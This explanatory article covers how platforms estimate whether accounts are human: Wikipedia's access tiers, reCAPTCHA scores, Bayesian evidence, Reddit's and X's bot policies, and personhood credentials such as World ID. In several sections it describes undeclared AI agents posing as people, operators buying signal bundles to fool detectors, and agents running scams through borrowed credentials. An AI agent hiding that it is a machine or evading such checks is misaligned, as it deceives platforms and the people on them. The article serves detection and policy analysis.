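# Graduated platform access based on probabilistic evidence of being human

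## How a platform estimates that an account is human and what the estimate controls

Graduated platform access lets an account on an online service do more as evidence accumulates that a person runs it. Platforms developed the practice to combat spam, vandalism and fraud. They now also rely on it against undeclared AI agents, which are language-model programs that browse, post and reply on their own without disclosing that they are machines.

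English Wikipedia, for example, gives accounts more access as they age and make edits. According to its user access levels page, a new account can edit most pages immediately but cannot create articles, rename pages, upload files or edit pages that administrators have "semi-protected". Those restrictions lapse when the account becomes "autoconfirmed", which happens once it has made ten edits and four days have passed since the first. At 30 days and 500 edits it becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit a further set of protected pages. The software grants both levels automatically. In April 2024, about 2.38 million accounts were autoconfirmed, most of them inactive, and only 70,049 were extended confirmed. Visitors can also edit without registering, and since November 2025 the software has given them a temporary account tied to a cookie in their browser, according to Wikipedia's temporary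 accounts page.

The four-day wait used to start at registration, so vandals created "sleeper" accounts, left them idle until the wait was over, and then made their ten edits in a few minutes. Since 5 May 2026 the wait has started at the first edit, which gives other editors a few days to look at what the account does. Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker where engineers plan changes to the software, records the change in *Reconfigure autoconfirmed group so that account age is counted from first edit*. One engineer reasoned that creating an account is "a very cheap action" and leaves little to inspect.

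Four days and ten edits are only a rough proxy for a person at the keyboard, though they are easy to compute and explain. Commercial systems gather more evidence and combine it into a human-likelihood score, a platform's estimate of the probability that a person runs an account or a session. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, a service that websites install to tell people from bots, works in the background of a page and returns a number for each request, from 0.0 ("very likely a bot") to 1.0 ("very likely a good interaction"). A site can ask for a separate score for each kind of action, such as registering or resetting a password, because abuse looks different in each. Google Cloud's *Detect and prevent account-related fraudulent activities on websites* describes another version Google sells, which models an account's usual activity over time and looks for departures from it.

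The site uses the score to assign each account an access tier, which is a level of permitted activity (reading, posting, voting, messaging, reach) for a range of scores. For a shop's payment page, Google Cloud's *Best practices for protection from automated threats* suggests two tiers: customers who score above 0.5 proceed without a challenge, while those who score 0.5 or below face limits on the number of attempts and the value of a purchase. For social sites, Google recommends sending risky comments to moderation and limiting how many unanswered friend requests abusive users can have.

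A step-up check is an extra test that a site requires only when the score is low or the requested action is risky. Google Cloud's example is a rule that challenges visitors who try to check out with a score below 0.1. At login, the test may be a code emailed to the visitor. English Wikipedia used to show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, to every newcomer who added an external link. In December 2025 it began showing one only when an outside service, hCaptcha, rates the editing session as suspicious, as an engineer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Temporary account adding URL on first Publish attempt gets hCaptcha request* (2025). Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reported that the hCaptcha trial had deterred "some bad-faith automated activity" and that all of the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis would adopt the service.

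### Three questions behind one number

A single score combines three questions whose answers can differ in practice: whether a person is present, whether this is the person's only account, and whether a person decided what the account posted.

Most of the evidence that platforms collect is about whether a person is present. This includes puzzles and liveness checks, which test, usually by camera, that a living person is there at that moment. X added a liveness check for suspect profiles in October 2026, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). But somebody can pass such a test and then hand the session to an agent, so evidence of presence becomes less reliable over time, and does so fastest for the accounts that a platform worries about.

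Evidence that a person is present also doesn't show how many accounts that person has, since someone with fifty accounts can be present on each of them. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for a part of the public web in which a person vouches for every visitor, cites Meta's estimate that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones. A perfect detector of human presence might remove many of the false accounts but very few of the duplicates. In a Sybil attack, a hostile operator runs many identities that pass as separate participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term, which comes from the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

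Authorship is the hardest of the three to get evidence about. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its scheme limits identities, not content, so a machine may have written the page that a person vouches for. Tools that record where a file came from do not settle authorship either. As *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out, they establish which device or program produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether a human made it without AI assistance. A platform can also mistake a person's post for a machine's. Someone who writes poorly in English may settle on an opinion, dictate it to a language model and paste in the result. A person was present and decided what to post, but both the text and the lack of typing suggest a machine.

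Whether a platform should mind that last case is a policy question that measurement can't settle, but measurement can keep the questions separate. Google moved partway toward this in April 2026, when it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes rules that a site can write using the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity as separate conditions. A shop can then admit a declared shopping agent and refuse an undeclared one, even if both would get the same score.

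### Combining the evidence

Take the question of presence alone, and suppose that every account belongs either to a person or to an agent. The platform starts from prior odds, the ratio of people to agents before it has looked at any particular account. If 5% of new accounts are agents, the prior odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1 in favour of a human. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the signal is if the account is human than if it is an agent:

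LR = P(signal | human) ÷ P(signal | agent)

Bayes' rule gives the updated, or posterior, odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x ÷ (1 + x). A signal with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Wikipedia follows the same logic for Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from, though it doesn't calculate odds. Editors with special permission to use Tor need 90 days and 100 edits to become autoconfirmed. The starting odds are presumably worse for Tor users, so it takes more evidence to reach the same confidence.

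Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given the class. Among people alone, the presence of one signal must not change how often the other appears, and likewise among agents alone. This condition often fails, and the failure can reverse the conclusion about an account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of people and 30% of agents connect from a data centre rather than a home, a ratio of 0.1. Suppose also that the browser's time zone does not match the location of the connection for 8% of people and 40% of agents, a ratio of 0.2. For an account that shows both signals, multiplying the ratios gives posterior odds of 19 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38, or a 28% chance of being human.

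However, a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a person's traffic through a distant server, produces both signals at once. Suppose that, among accounts connecting from data centres, 60% of those run by people and 75% of those run by agents also show the mismatch. Once the platform has counted the data centre, the mismatch has a ratio of only 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. The correct odds are 19 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.52, and the chance that the account is human is 60%. The naive calculation counted the VPN against the person twice. Double counting can also favour agents. An operator who runs an agent through a real phone gains several device signals that suggest a human, and the platform should count them roughly as one.

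Google describes the two ends of its scale in words but does not promise that 70% of the requests scoring 0.7 come from people. A site therefore cannot read 0.5 as an even chance that a request comes from a person without checking. Google suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold and advises each site to watch its own traffic before settling on another, which is sensible advice for a score that ranks requests from worse to better.

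### Errors, thresholds and base rates

Whatever score a platform requires, it will treat some real people as agents (false positives) and some agents as people (misses). Raising the required score reduces misses but increases false positives.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of agents that the detector flags against the share of people that it flags. The slider described in Google Cloud's *Install policy-based challenge keys on websites* runs from one end of the curve to the other. At 0.0 the site challenges nobody, and at 1.0 it challenges every request. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal between those ends, and a good detector's curve lies far above it. Changing the threshold only moves the site to another point on the same curve. The site needs better evidence to get a better curve, and the curve moves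 toward the diagonal as agents imitate people more closely.

Where to stand on the curve depends on what the errors cost. Refusing an account is worthwhile when the chance that it is an agent, times the harm of admitting an agent, exceeds the chance that it is human, times the harm of refusing a person. Rearranged, the site should refuse when

odds of human < harm of a miss ÷ harm of a false positive

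If refusing a person is four times as bad as admitting an agent, the site should refuse only accounts whose odds of being human are below 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Admitting an agent does little harm if the account only reads, but more if it messages ten thousand strangers, which is why different actions should have different thresholds.

Suppose that 1,000,000 accounts sign up and 5% of them are agents. The detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 agents and 19,000 of the 950,000 people, so about 29% of the 66,500 flagged accounts belong to people. The odds form gives the same answer. The odds that an account is human start at 19 to 1, and a flag multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.95, which gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a probability of about 29%.

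This figure also depends on the base rate, the share of agents among the accounts the detector examines, so it can't be calculated from the detector's two percentages alone.

| Agents among 1,000,000 sign-ups | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 16,000 | 8% |

A given platform's row is hard to determine. Meta's figure of 4% false accounts is near the middle row, but it refers to accounts active in a given month rather than to sign-ups, and a false account need not be an agent. The result also depends heavily on whether the detector is judging accounts or requests. On the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, people generated only 47% of requests for web pages as of December 2025, according to figures in *Clear Human Web*. If a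 site ran the same detector on requests in that mixture, only about 2% of what it flagged would be human. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore doesn't show what share of flagged cases are human unless the vendor also gives a base rate.

### What a middle tier changes

With 19,000 people and 47,500 agents flagged, refusing every flagged account is worthwhile only if refusing a person is less than 2.5 times as bad as admitting an agent. Many platforms would consider it worse than that. But they also have options between admitting and refusing an account, and some flagged accounts are more suspicious than others.

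Suppose that the lowest scores hold 30,000 agents and 1,000 people, and that the other flagged accounts, in a middle band, comprise 17,500 agents and 18,000 people. In the middle band the score has run out of information, since the odds are about even. The site can refuse the lowest band and give the middle one a restricted tier, in which accounts may read and may submit posts for moderation, together with a step-up check that lifts the restriction. Say that 90% of people pass the check and 20% of agents do. (The split and the pass rates are again invented.)

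| Policy | People shut out or still restricted | Agents with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off, refuse all flagged accounts | 19,000 | 2,500 |
| Single cut-off, refuse only the lowest band | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Refuse the lowest band, check the middle band | 2,800 | 6,000 |

The tiered policy does the least harm overall unless the platform thinks that admitting an agent is more than about 4.6 times as bad as shutting out a person, or that shutting out a person is more than about 7.8 times as bad as admitting an agent. Between those limits, it does better than the other policies because the check adds evidence where the platform is most unsure. The tiered policy is not the best in either column alone. Its benefit is larger than the table shows, because the 1,800 people who fail the check can still read and submit posts. However, 18,000 people have to take a check that they did nothing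 to deserve.

Real checks can be much less accurate than this one. An estimate on Wikimedia Phabricator was that 20 to 30% of people failed Wikipedia's old CAPTCHAs, which kept out 66 to 99% of spambots. If 30% of people failed and only 66% of bots were kept out, the tiered policy would leave 6,400 people shut out or restricted and 8,450 agents with full access. That is still fewer total errors than either single cut-off produces.

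The check has to use different evidence from the score, or it repeats the double counting described above. For example, a privacy extension that lowers someone's score may also stop the puzzle from loading. People also have to pass the check more often than agents do. If both pass at the same rate, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, so passing doesn't change the estimate and the check only inconveniences users.

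The arithmetic is also limited because it counts accounts rather than the operators behind them. An operator running a Sybil attack does not need any particular account to get through. If the detector misses 5% of agents, an operator who opens 20 accounts will get one through on average, and has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through if the outcomes are independent. An operator who learns from the refusals will probably do better.

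People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what platforms should do. Some would keep graded scoring and improve it, because they think many weak signals, each with modest consequences, can limit agents without requiring identity documents from everyone. Others would replace the scores with proof of personhood, in particular a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are and limits each person to one credential per issuer. A third group would stop sorting accounts into human and machine, and would have platforms judge what an account does and who is responsible for it.

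## The case for graded scoring

Supporters of graded scoring claim that a platform can make large numbers of fake accounts unprofitable while asking little of most people, not that it can prove who is human. In 2025, bot farms on Reddit were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories, and one moderator proposed requiring accounts to be a year old before they could use it. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers the advertising industry, quoted the moderator's reasoning: "Increase the $ cost of bot farming to reduce bot farms". On this view, an agent that evades detection is a serious failure only if the account earns back what the operator spent on it.

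### What an operator earns from an account

In the simplest model, an operator keeps opening accounts as long as

value per action × actions allowed per day × days before removal > cost per account

The value of an action, such as a post, vote or message, is what somebody will pay for it minus the cost of producing it. Many people buy such actions. According to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, which cites reporting by TechCrunch, bots on Reddit pose as ordinary users to promote companies, and they also repost links and drive traffic to other sites.

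Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post is worth $0.02 to the operator of an account, the site allows 5 posts a day and an account costs $2. The account earns $0.10 a day and breaks even after 20 days. If the platform removes it after 10 days, it has earned $1 and the operator has lost $1. If it survives for 100 days, it earns $10. When each account loses $1, using automation to open more of them only increases the operator's total loss.

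An access tier can change any of the four terms. The table shows the effect of applying one rule at a time to the account that survives for 100 days and earns $10.

| Rule for low-scoring accounts | Term it changes | Account earns | Account costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post a day instead of five | Actions per day | $2 | $2 |
| Posts reach a tenth of the usual audience | Value per action | $1 | $2 |
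| Closer review, with removal after 10 days | Days before removal | $1 | $2 |
| Step-up check that costs the operator $9 | Cost per account | $10 | $11 |
| No posting for the first 30 days | Days on which the account can earn | $7.40 | $2 |

The last rule, a 30-day wait, has the least effect here because it depends on detection. If the platform removes 1% of agents each day, they last 100 days on average and 74% of them outlast the wait. If it removes 10% each day, they last 10 days on average, only 4% outlast the wait, and expected earnings fall from $1 to 4 cents. A waiting period therefore helps a platform that can detect agents during the wait, but idle accounts give it little evidence, as Wikipedia's sleeper accounts showed.

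The model also partly addresses the case of an operator who opens 20 accounts to get one past the detector. At $2 each, the successful account has effectively cost $40, and if it earns $0.10 a day, it takes 400 days to pay for itself. The cost could be lower if the operator can reuse a phone number or device from the 19 that failed.

People, meanwhile, may not notice the rules at all. Someone who comments once a week never reaches a limit of one post a day.

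The weak point is the number of days before removal. Agents survive longer as they get better at imitating people, and in this example the operator makes a profit once an agent survives more than 20 days. The other three terms don't depend on recognising agents, so a platform with a failing detector can still restrict what new accounts do. But a graded system lifts its restrictions as an account gains standing, so an agent that lasts long enough gets the same allowance as a person. The platform can keep the restrictions longer, but then honest newcomers wait longer too.

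### Why honest newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated the smallest loss a community must accept from how it treats newcomers when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up each name's past actions. After every round, some players leave for good and new ones replace them.

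Cooperation is easy to sustain when names are permanent, because the others can punish a cheat in the next round. But if players can change names at will, a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer. The players could agree that everyone will stop cooperating after any offence, but then one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

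The convention that the paper calls "paying your dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. Nobody then benefits from cheating and starting again under a new name, because their losses as a newcomer would be at least as large as their gains from cheating.

The formulas in the paper's 1999 manuscript show how large the dues are. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer loses about 1.05 points in the first round and, over an average stay of ten rounds, wins back about half of that at the expense of later newcomers. The average payoff is about 5% below full cooperation, or about 11% below if a fifth of the players leave each round, so dues lower the average payoff most in communities with high turnover. Friedman and Resnick prove that as long as names are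 free, no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, so the community can't avoid this loss by designing cleverer rules.

Access tiers probably cause a larger loss than this minimum. In the model, an established player who cheats a newcomer gains half of what the newcomer loses. A newcomer whose post sits in a moderation queue also loses something, but nobody receives it. The paper notes that slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient than dues that go to established members.

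Suspicion also does harm that points don't measure. In one of the paper's examples, someone claiming to be a 15-year-old girl spent months deceiving an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. Members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were such parents. Many had already stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

The result needs care when the newcomers are AI agents, because each player in the model uses only one name at a time. An operator can put a thousand agents through a waiting period at once, and waiting is almost no burden to software. An account fee would cost the operator money, but Friedman and Resnick show that the best fee will often exclude some poorer people and still fail to deter the wealthiest cheats. They proposed an early version of the personhood credential, with one name per person in each community.

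### Reddit's 2026 policy

Reddit announced a graded policy on 25 March 2026, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set it out in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit's competitor Digg had shut down earlier that month after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

Since 31 March, Reddit has labelled the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Apps built with Reddit's own developer tools get the label "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or that developers have registered get "App". A moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a script for routine chores could also get a label, so Reddit encourages people to keep automation on a separate account.

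Reddit removes an average of 100,000 spam accounts and harmful bots outright each day, often before anyone sees their posts. PPC Land corrected its report to clarify that this was a long-standing rate, not a new crackdown.

Accounts that only look automated, for instance because they post too fast, fall in between. Reddit may ask such an account to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict it if it fails. Huffman wrote in his post that these checks would be "rare" and promised that they would not apply to most users. Reddit will also use reports from users, including informal comments that call out a suspected bot, to help detect automated accounts.

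Huffman ranked the possible checks by how much they ask of the user:

- **Passkeys**, which are login keys that a person unlocks on a phone or another device, come first. Huffman called them "a great starting point", while conceding that they show only that "a human probably did something".
- **Biometric services run by other companies** come next. His example was World ID, which aims to show that someone is a distinct person without asking for a name or a government document.
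- **Government ID checks** come last, for countries such as the UK and Australia that require them. He described them as "the least secure, least private, and least preferred".

To check that some accounts are run by humans, Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit says it will choose methods that don't reveal a user's real-world identity to Reddit or the user's Reddit activity to the company doing the check.

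Reddit's policy mainly addresses whether a human is using the site, and it deliberately does not cover whether that person writes with AI. Huffman expects people to write with AI and finds the results annoying, but he has no plans for a sitewide rule against them, although each community can set its own. He said in an interview, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, that he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit right now, "regardless of the tooling you're using".

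In June, Huffman wrote that Reddit's systems prevent up to 23 million views of spam a day and revoke nearly 2 million inauthentic votes, according to a second report by PPC Land (2026). In July the company added that it stops about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). It now examines signals when someone creates an account, and uses language models to find coordinated behaviour that its older systems missed. Users' exposure to spam in the first three months of 2026 was 20% lower than a year earlier, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam et les faux comptes* (2026).

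These measures affect different terms of the deterrence model. Early removal shortens an account's life, revoking votes makes each vote worth less to its buyer, and the checks raise the cost of an account. Reddit removes about four accounts for every spam post or comment it stops. This may mean that it catches most of these accounts before they post, or that the two counts cover different things.

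On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced a plan to make logging in the norm, which would affect far more people. The homepage will stay open to logged-out visitors, according to Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, and Huffman wants people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on. Reddit will test the change outside the United States first, as Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit will force users to log in as AI is killing search traffic*. Both headlines link the plan to AI's effect on search, so bots may not be the main reason for it. The plan would still help with scoring, because an account builds up a history that an anonymous visitor doesn't have. But 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter were logged out, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years of open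 browsing*, so the change could affect up to 60% of visitors and is hard to describe as requiring little of most people.

### X's liveness checks

In October 2026, X added a liveness check for accounts whose activity suggests a bot. Users can submit a selfie video or confirm through Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. Hutchinson reports that X will soon offer a third option, waving a hand in front of the camera. The check is compulsory for flagged accounts, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026).

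X's policy is similar to Reddit's, since both companies leave most accounts alone and challenge the suspicious ones. But X can require users to reveal more at the first challenge, because a selfie video, unlike a passkey, shows the user's face.

### What the published figures leave out

Neither company has published its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many people their systems flag or how many agents they miss. They also haven't said how many accounts they have challenged or what share passed. X could report part of this using the recognised error measures for liveness tests in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, which *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) covers. Those measures would show how well the camera test tells a live face from a fake one, but not how often X challenges people who did nothing wrong.

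Reddit's 100,000 removals a day are not a measure of its error rate. If 1% were mistakes, Reddit would be wrongly removing 1,000 people a day, and the published total would be the same. A high count could mean that detection is good or that many operators are trying to get past it.

Testing the deterrence argument would require data on how long agents survive before Reddit removes them and what their operators paid. The public evidence is mixed. Operators are still creating accounts in large numbers after years of removals, so removal evidently hasn't deterred them all. The model predicts this when an account costs almost nothing, because even a tiny chance of success justifies another attempt. The 20% fall in exposure to spam is better evidence in Reddit's favour, since it measures what users see. However, it covers only the spam that Reddit can recognise, so an agent that passes for a person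 would not be counted.

### Operators who do not need a profit

The deterrence model assumes that operators want to make money, but some don't. In 2018 Reddit said it had removed a "few hundred accounts" that it believed were linked to Russian entities and had spread misleading information (Vanian, 2018, *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman Acknowledges Users Shared Russia Propaganda*). At the $2 an account used above, 300 accounts would cost $600. Even at $100 each, they would cost $30,000, which is very little for a government.

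Defenders of graded scoring can reply that a political operator still has a budget, and that limits reduce what it buys. If a $2 account makes 5 posts a day for 10 days, each post costs 4 cents, and $10,000 buys 250,000 posts. If new accounts can post only once a day, each post costs 20 cents and the same money buys 50,000. Limits on reach reduce the effect further. Friedman and Resnick include such players in their model, as a small fraction who "thrive on sowing discord". The dues convention still holds because it limits the damage these players do, even though dues can't deter someone who doesn't care about the payoff.

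The reply works for campaigns that depend on volume, but it is much weaker where a few accounts are enough, for example to swing a vote or set the tone in a small community. The platform then has to find those particular accounts, and making accounts more expensive does little to help.

### Signals that come as a bundle

An ordinary VPN can lead a platform to double-count evidence by accident, and operators can cause worse double-counting on purpose. They can buy an old account bundled with a working phone number, a home internet connection and a matching browser profile. The platform may then treat each signal from that one purchase as separate evidence of a person.

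Suppose a platform checks five signals, each of which appears in 60% of people's accounts and 20% of agents' accounts. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signals were independent, an account with all five would have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243. An account that started at even odds would end with a 99.6% chance of being human.

Now suppose that the same 20% of agents show all five signals, because their operators bought the bundle. The signals also go together for people, since somebody who uses an ordinary phone at home tends to have all of them, so suppose that 50% of people show all five. The true ratio for the full set is then 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and the chance that the account is human is only 71%. The platform treats the signals as five separate pieces of evidence, but together they are weaker evidence than one signal alone.

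Selling faked signals as a bundle also weakens deterrence. If each of five signals cost $2 to fake separately, an operator would spend $10 per account. A seller who already has the phones and connections may supply all five for much less, and software that imitates human typing costs little per account once somebody has written it. Adding a sixth signal may therefore barely raise the operator's costs if sellers can include it in the same package.

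Platforms can fix part of this by measuring how often whole combinations of signals occur among known people and known agents, instead of multiplying the ratios for each signal. But the known agents are mostly those the platform has already caught. If accounts using the best bundles go undetected, the platform counts them as people in its data and overestimates how strongly those combinations indicate a human.

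A more promising response is to compare accounts. A seller who supplies the same bundle to thousands of accounts may leave the same traces on all of them, such as browser profiles that match too closely or phone numbers issued in one batch, which a platform will miss if it checks accounts one at a time. Once it finds such a group, it can remove all the accounts together, which shortens the life of every account in the batch. Reddit's search for coordinated behaviour uses this approach. Comparing accounts works best against large operations, which are the ones deterrence is meant to stop, and does little against someone who runs five carefully separated accounts.

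## The case for replacing scores with proof of personhood

Supporters of proof of personhood argue that platforms should stop inferring humanity from signals and instead ask for a credential that only a living person can obtain. Someone who runs five carefully separated accounts is hard to catch because each account looks like a person's on its own, and supporters expect AI to make every agent's account look that way. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of this view.

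The argument for proof of personhood has two premises. The first is that AI systems are becoming indistinguishable from people online in their writing, the faces and voices they can imitate, and how they navigate websites. The second is that they are cheap to multiply, because the price of any given level of ability keeps falling and anyone can run openly released models. The premises matter most in combination, because operators could always hire people to write convincing posts, but wages kept those campaigns small, and bots that cost almost nothing used to be easy to detect.

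As agents get better at imitating people, a platform that relies on scores has to flag more people to catch the same share of agents. The detector described earlier caught 95% of agents while flagging 2% of people. If the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and better imitation halves the distance between the two curves, the platform has to flag 42% of people to keep catching 95% of agents. If the distance halves again, it has to flag 76%. Adler and colleagues expect this trade-off, and warn that sites may have to restrict a substantial part of what people do to reduce AI abuse significantly.

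The calculation shows that scoring fails if agents come to match people on everything a platform can observe. It doesn't show how close agents are to doing so, and a platform can also limit what new accounts do without recognising agents. But a supporter of credentials only has to show that scoring is unlikely to work in the long term, not that it has already failed.

Adler and colleagues therefore rely on AI's inability to pass as a person in the physical world or to forge advanced cryptography. Enrolment can use the physical limit indirectly. For example, a passport counts as evidence because its holder once went through some steps in person. The cryptographic limit depends on particular mathematical problems with no known efficient solution when the paper came out, so an issuer would have to replace its scheme if somebody found an attack on it.

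### From enrolment to pseudonym

An issuer, which may be a government, a company or a non-profit, first checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. It can rely on an identity document, a biometric such as an iris pattern, or people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant. By the World Bank's count, 800 million people have no legal identity, and they may not have an identity document to show.

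In one design that Adler and colleagues sketch, the applicant holds a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The applicant keeps the private key secret, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid credentials, with one entry per person. The issuer has to record whom it has enrolled to stop people enrolling twice, but it doesn't have to record which entry is whose. It can record that a passport number has been used without linking the passport to the key.

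When the holder joins a forum, the forum needs to check that the holder's private key matches some entry on the list. If the forum learned which entry, it could share that information with other sites and track the holder across them. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing any other information.

In a thought experiment, a tunnel runs in a ring from a single entrance, with a locked door halfway round. A woman goes in by the left or right branch while a guard looks away, and the guard then calls out the branch by which she must return. She can always obey if she has a key to the door, but otherwise she can obey only when she happens to have picked that branch, which is half the time. Someone without a key has about a one in a million chance of obeying 20 times in a row, so the guard soon believes that she has one, though he has never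 seen it. If a million different keys open the door, one for each person on the issuer's list, the guard learns that she has one of them, but not which.

In practice, the holder's phone does this by computing a mathematical proof. Unchained's *World opens ProveKit to developers letting phones prove age without sharing IDs* reports that, in the developer's own benchmarks, one set of tools took two to three seconds to make a proof on an iPhone SE 3 and under 30 seconds on a cheap Android phone.

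The forum now knows that the new member holds a credential, but it couldn't tell if the same person joined 50 times. So the phone also computes a code, which cryptographers call a nullifier, from the private key and the identity of the site:

nullifier = f(private key, site)

The function f always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output to the key. A holder who returns to the forum produces the same code, so the forum can refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The same holder produces a different code at a dating site, and the two sites cannot match them. The proof must also cover this code, called the nullifier, or a holder could make up a new one on each visit. The *world id primitives* documentation on docs.rs describes a code that also depends on the action in World ID, the largest system of this type. A site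 can therefore limit each person to one account and one vote per poll.

The issuer and the sites cannot use the credential to link a person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. But sites can still recognise a visitor by other means, such as browser configuration.

If this works, honest newcomers also benefit. Someone with a single credential can't abandon an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one, so a community has much less reason to treat newcomers worse than established members, the practice Friedman and Resnick described.

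### World ID

Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, developed World ID around the Orb, a football-sized device that photographs a person's face and irises. When the holder later needs to prove who is using the credential, an app compares the view from the phone's camera with the Orb's encrypted record (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI when they published their paper. They disclosed Altman's role in both companies and said they were not endorsing World ID.

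About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Published counts are hard to compare because people can open an account without a scan. In April 2025 there were 26.1 million World IDs, but an Orb had verified only 12.35 million people, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. The 17.9 million are therefore probably people who have been scanned, up from the 10 million that Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks* reported in January 2025. That growth is fast, but Reddit, which has named World ID as a possible check, has more than seven times as many daily visitors as World ID has sign-ups.

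The company has been signing up partners faster than Americans. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that Tinder is expanding a pilot program from Japan to the United States so that users can check that a real person is behind a profile, and that World's foundation raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

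The Zoom product went on general sale to businesses on 18 October 2026. It compares the Orb's image of a participant's face with a live selfie and with frames from the video call, and displays a "Human" badge beside the participant if all three match. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) lists Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds among the first partners. Nusca describes Bain Capital and VanEck as adopting the technology, while Torpey cites a report that partners for the wider banking suite were still exploring it and that World had named no bank as a customer. Pantera and Bain Capital's crypto arm have bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from companies with no stake in the project.

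World paid people in that cryptocurrency to enrol, and regulators objected. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there, because they had obtained consent by offering tokens. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy commission ordered a halt on similar grounds, calling the tokens "undue influence". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had stopped the scanning in May 2024 after finding the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project, according to Torpey. Some governments had lifted earlier restrictions by the time Adler and colleagues wrote.

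### Handing over, renting and stealing a credential

A credential limits how many accounts a person can open at a site, but it doesn't show who operates an account afterwards. The simplest way to get around it is for the holder to let an agent operate the account.

Adler and colleagues accept that this will happen. They give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and has it run a romance scam. They reply that a scammer with one profile does much less damage than a scammer with hundreds, and that the site can ban the scammer for good. This is a fair reply for scams, but a single account can still fill a discussion. Suppose that agents run 10% of a forum's credentialed accounts, and that each agent posts 20 times a day while each person posts once. The agents then write 69% of the posts. The forum needs to limit posts per credential as well as accounts. A limit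 of five posts a day would reduce the agents' share to 36%. A limit of one would reduce it to 10%, but would also restrict people who want to post more often.

*Prevent Double Human*, by signumgc, reports that World's AgentKit, announced in March 2026, lets verified people lend their World ID to AI agents. Adler and colleagues count such delegation among the benefits of credentials, since a site can hold a real person responsible for an agent without learning the person's name. This helps when an agent is declared, but an undeclared agent uses the holder's account.

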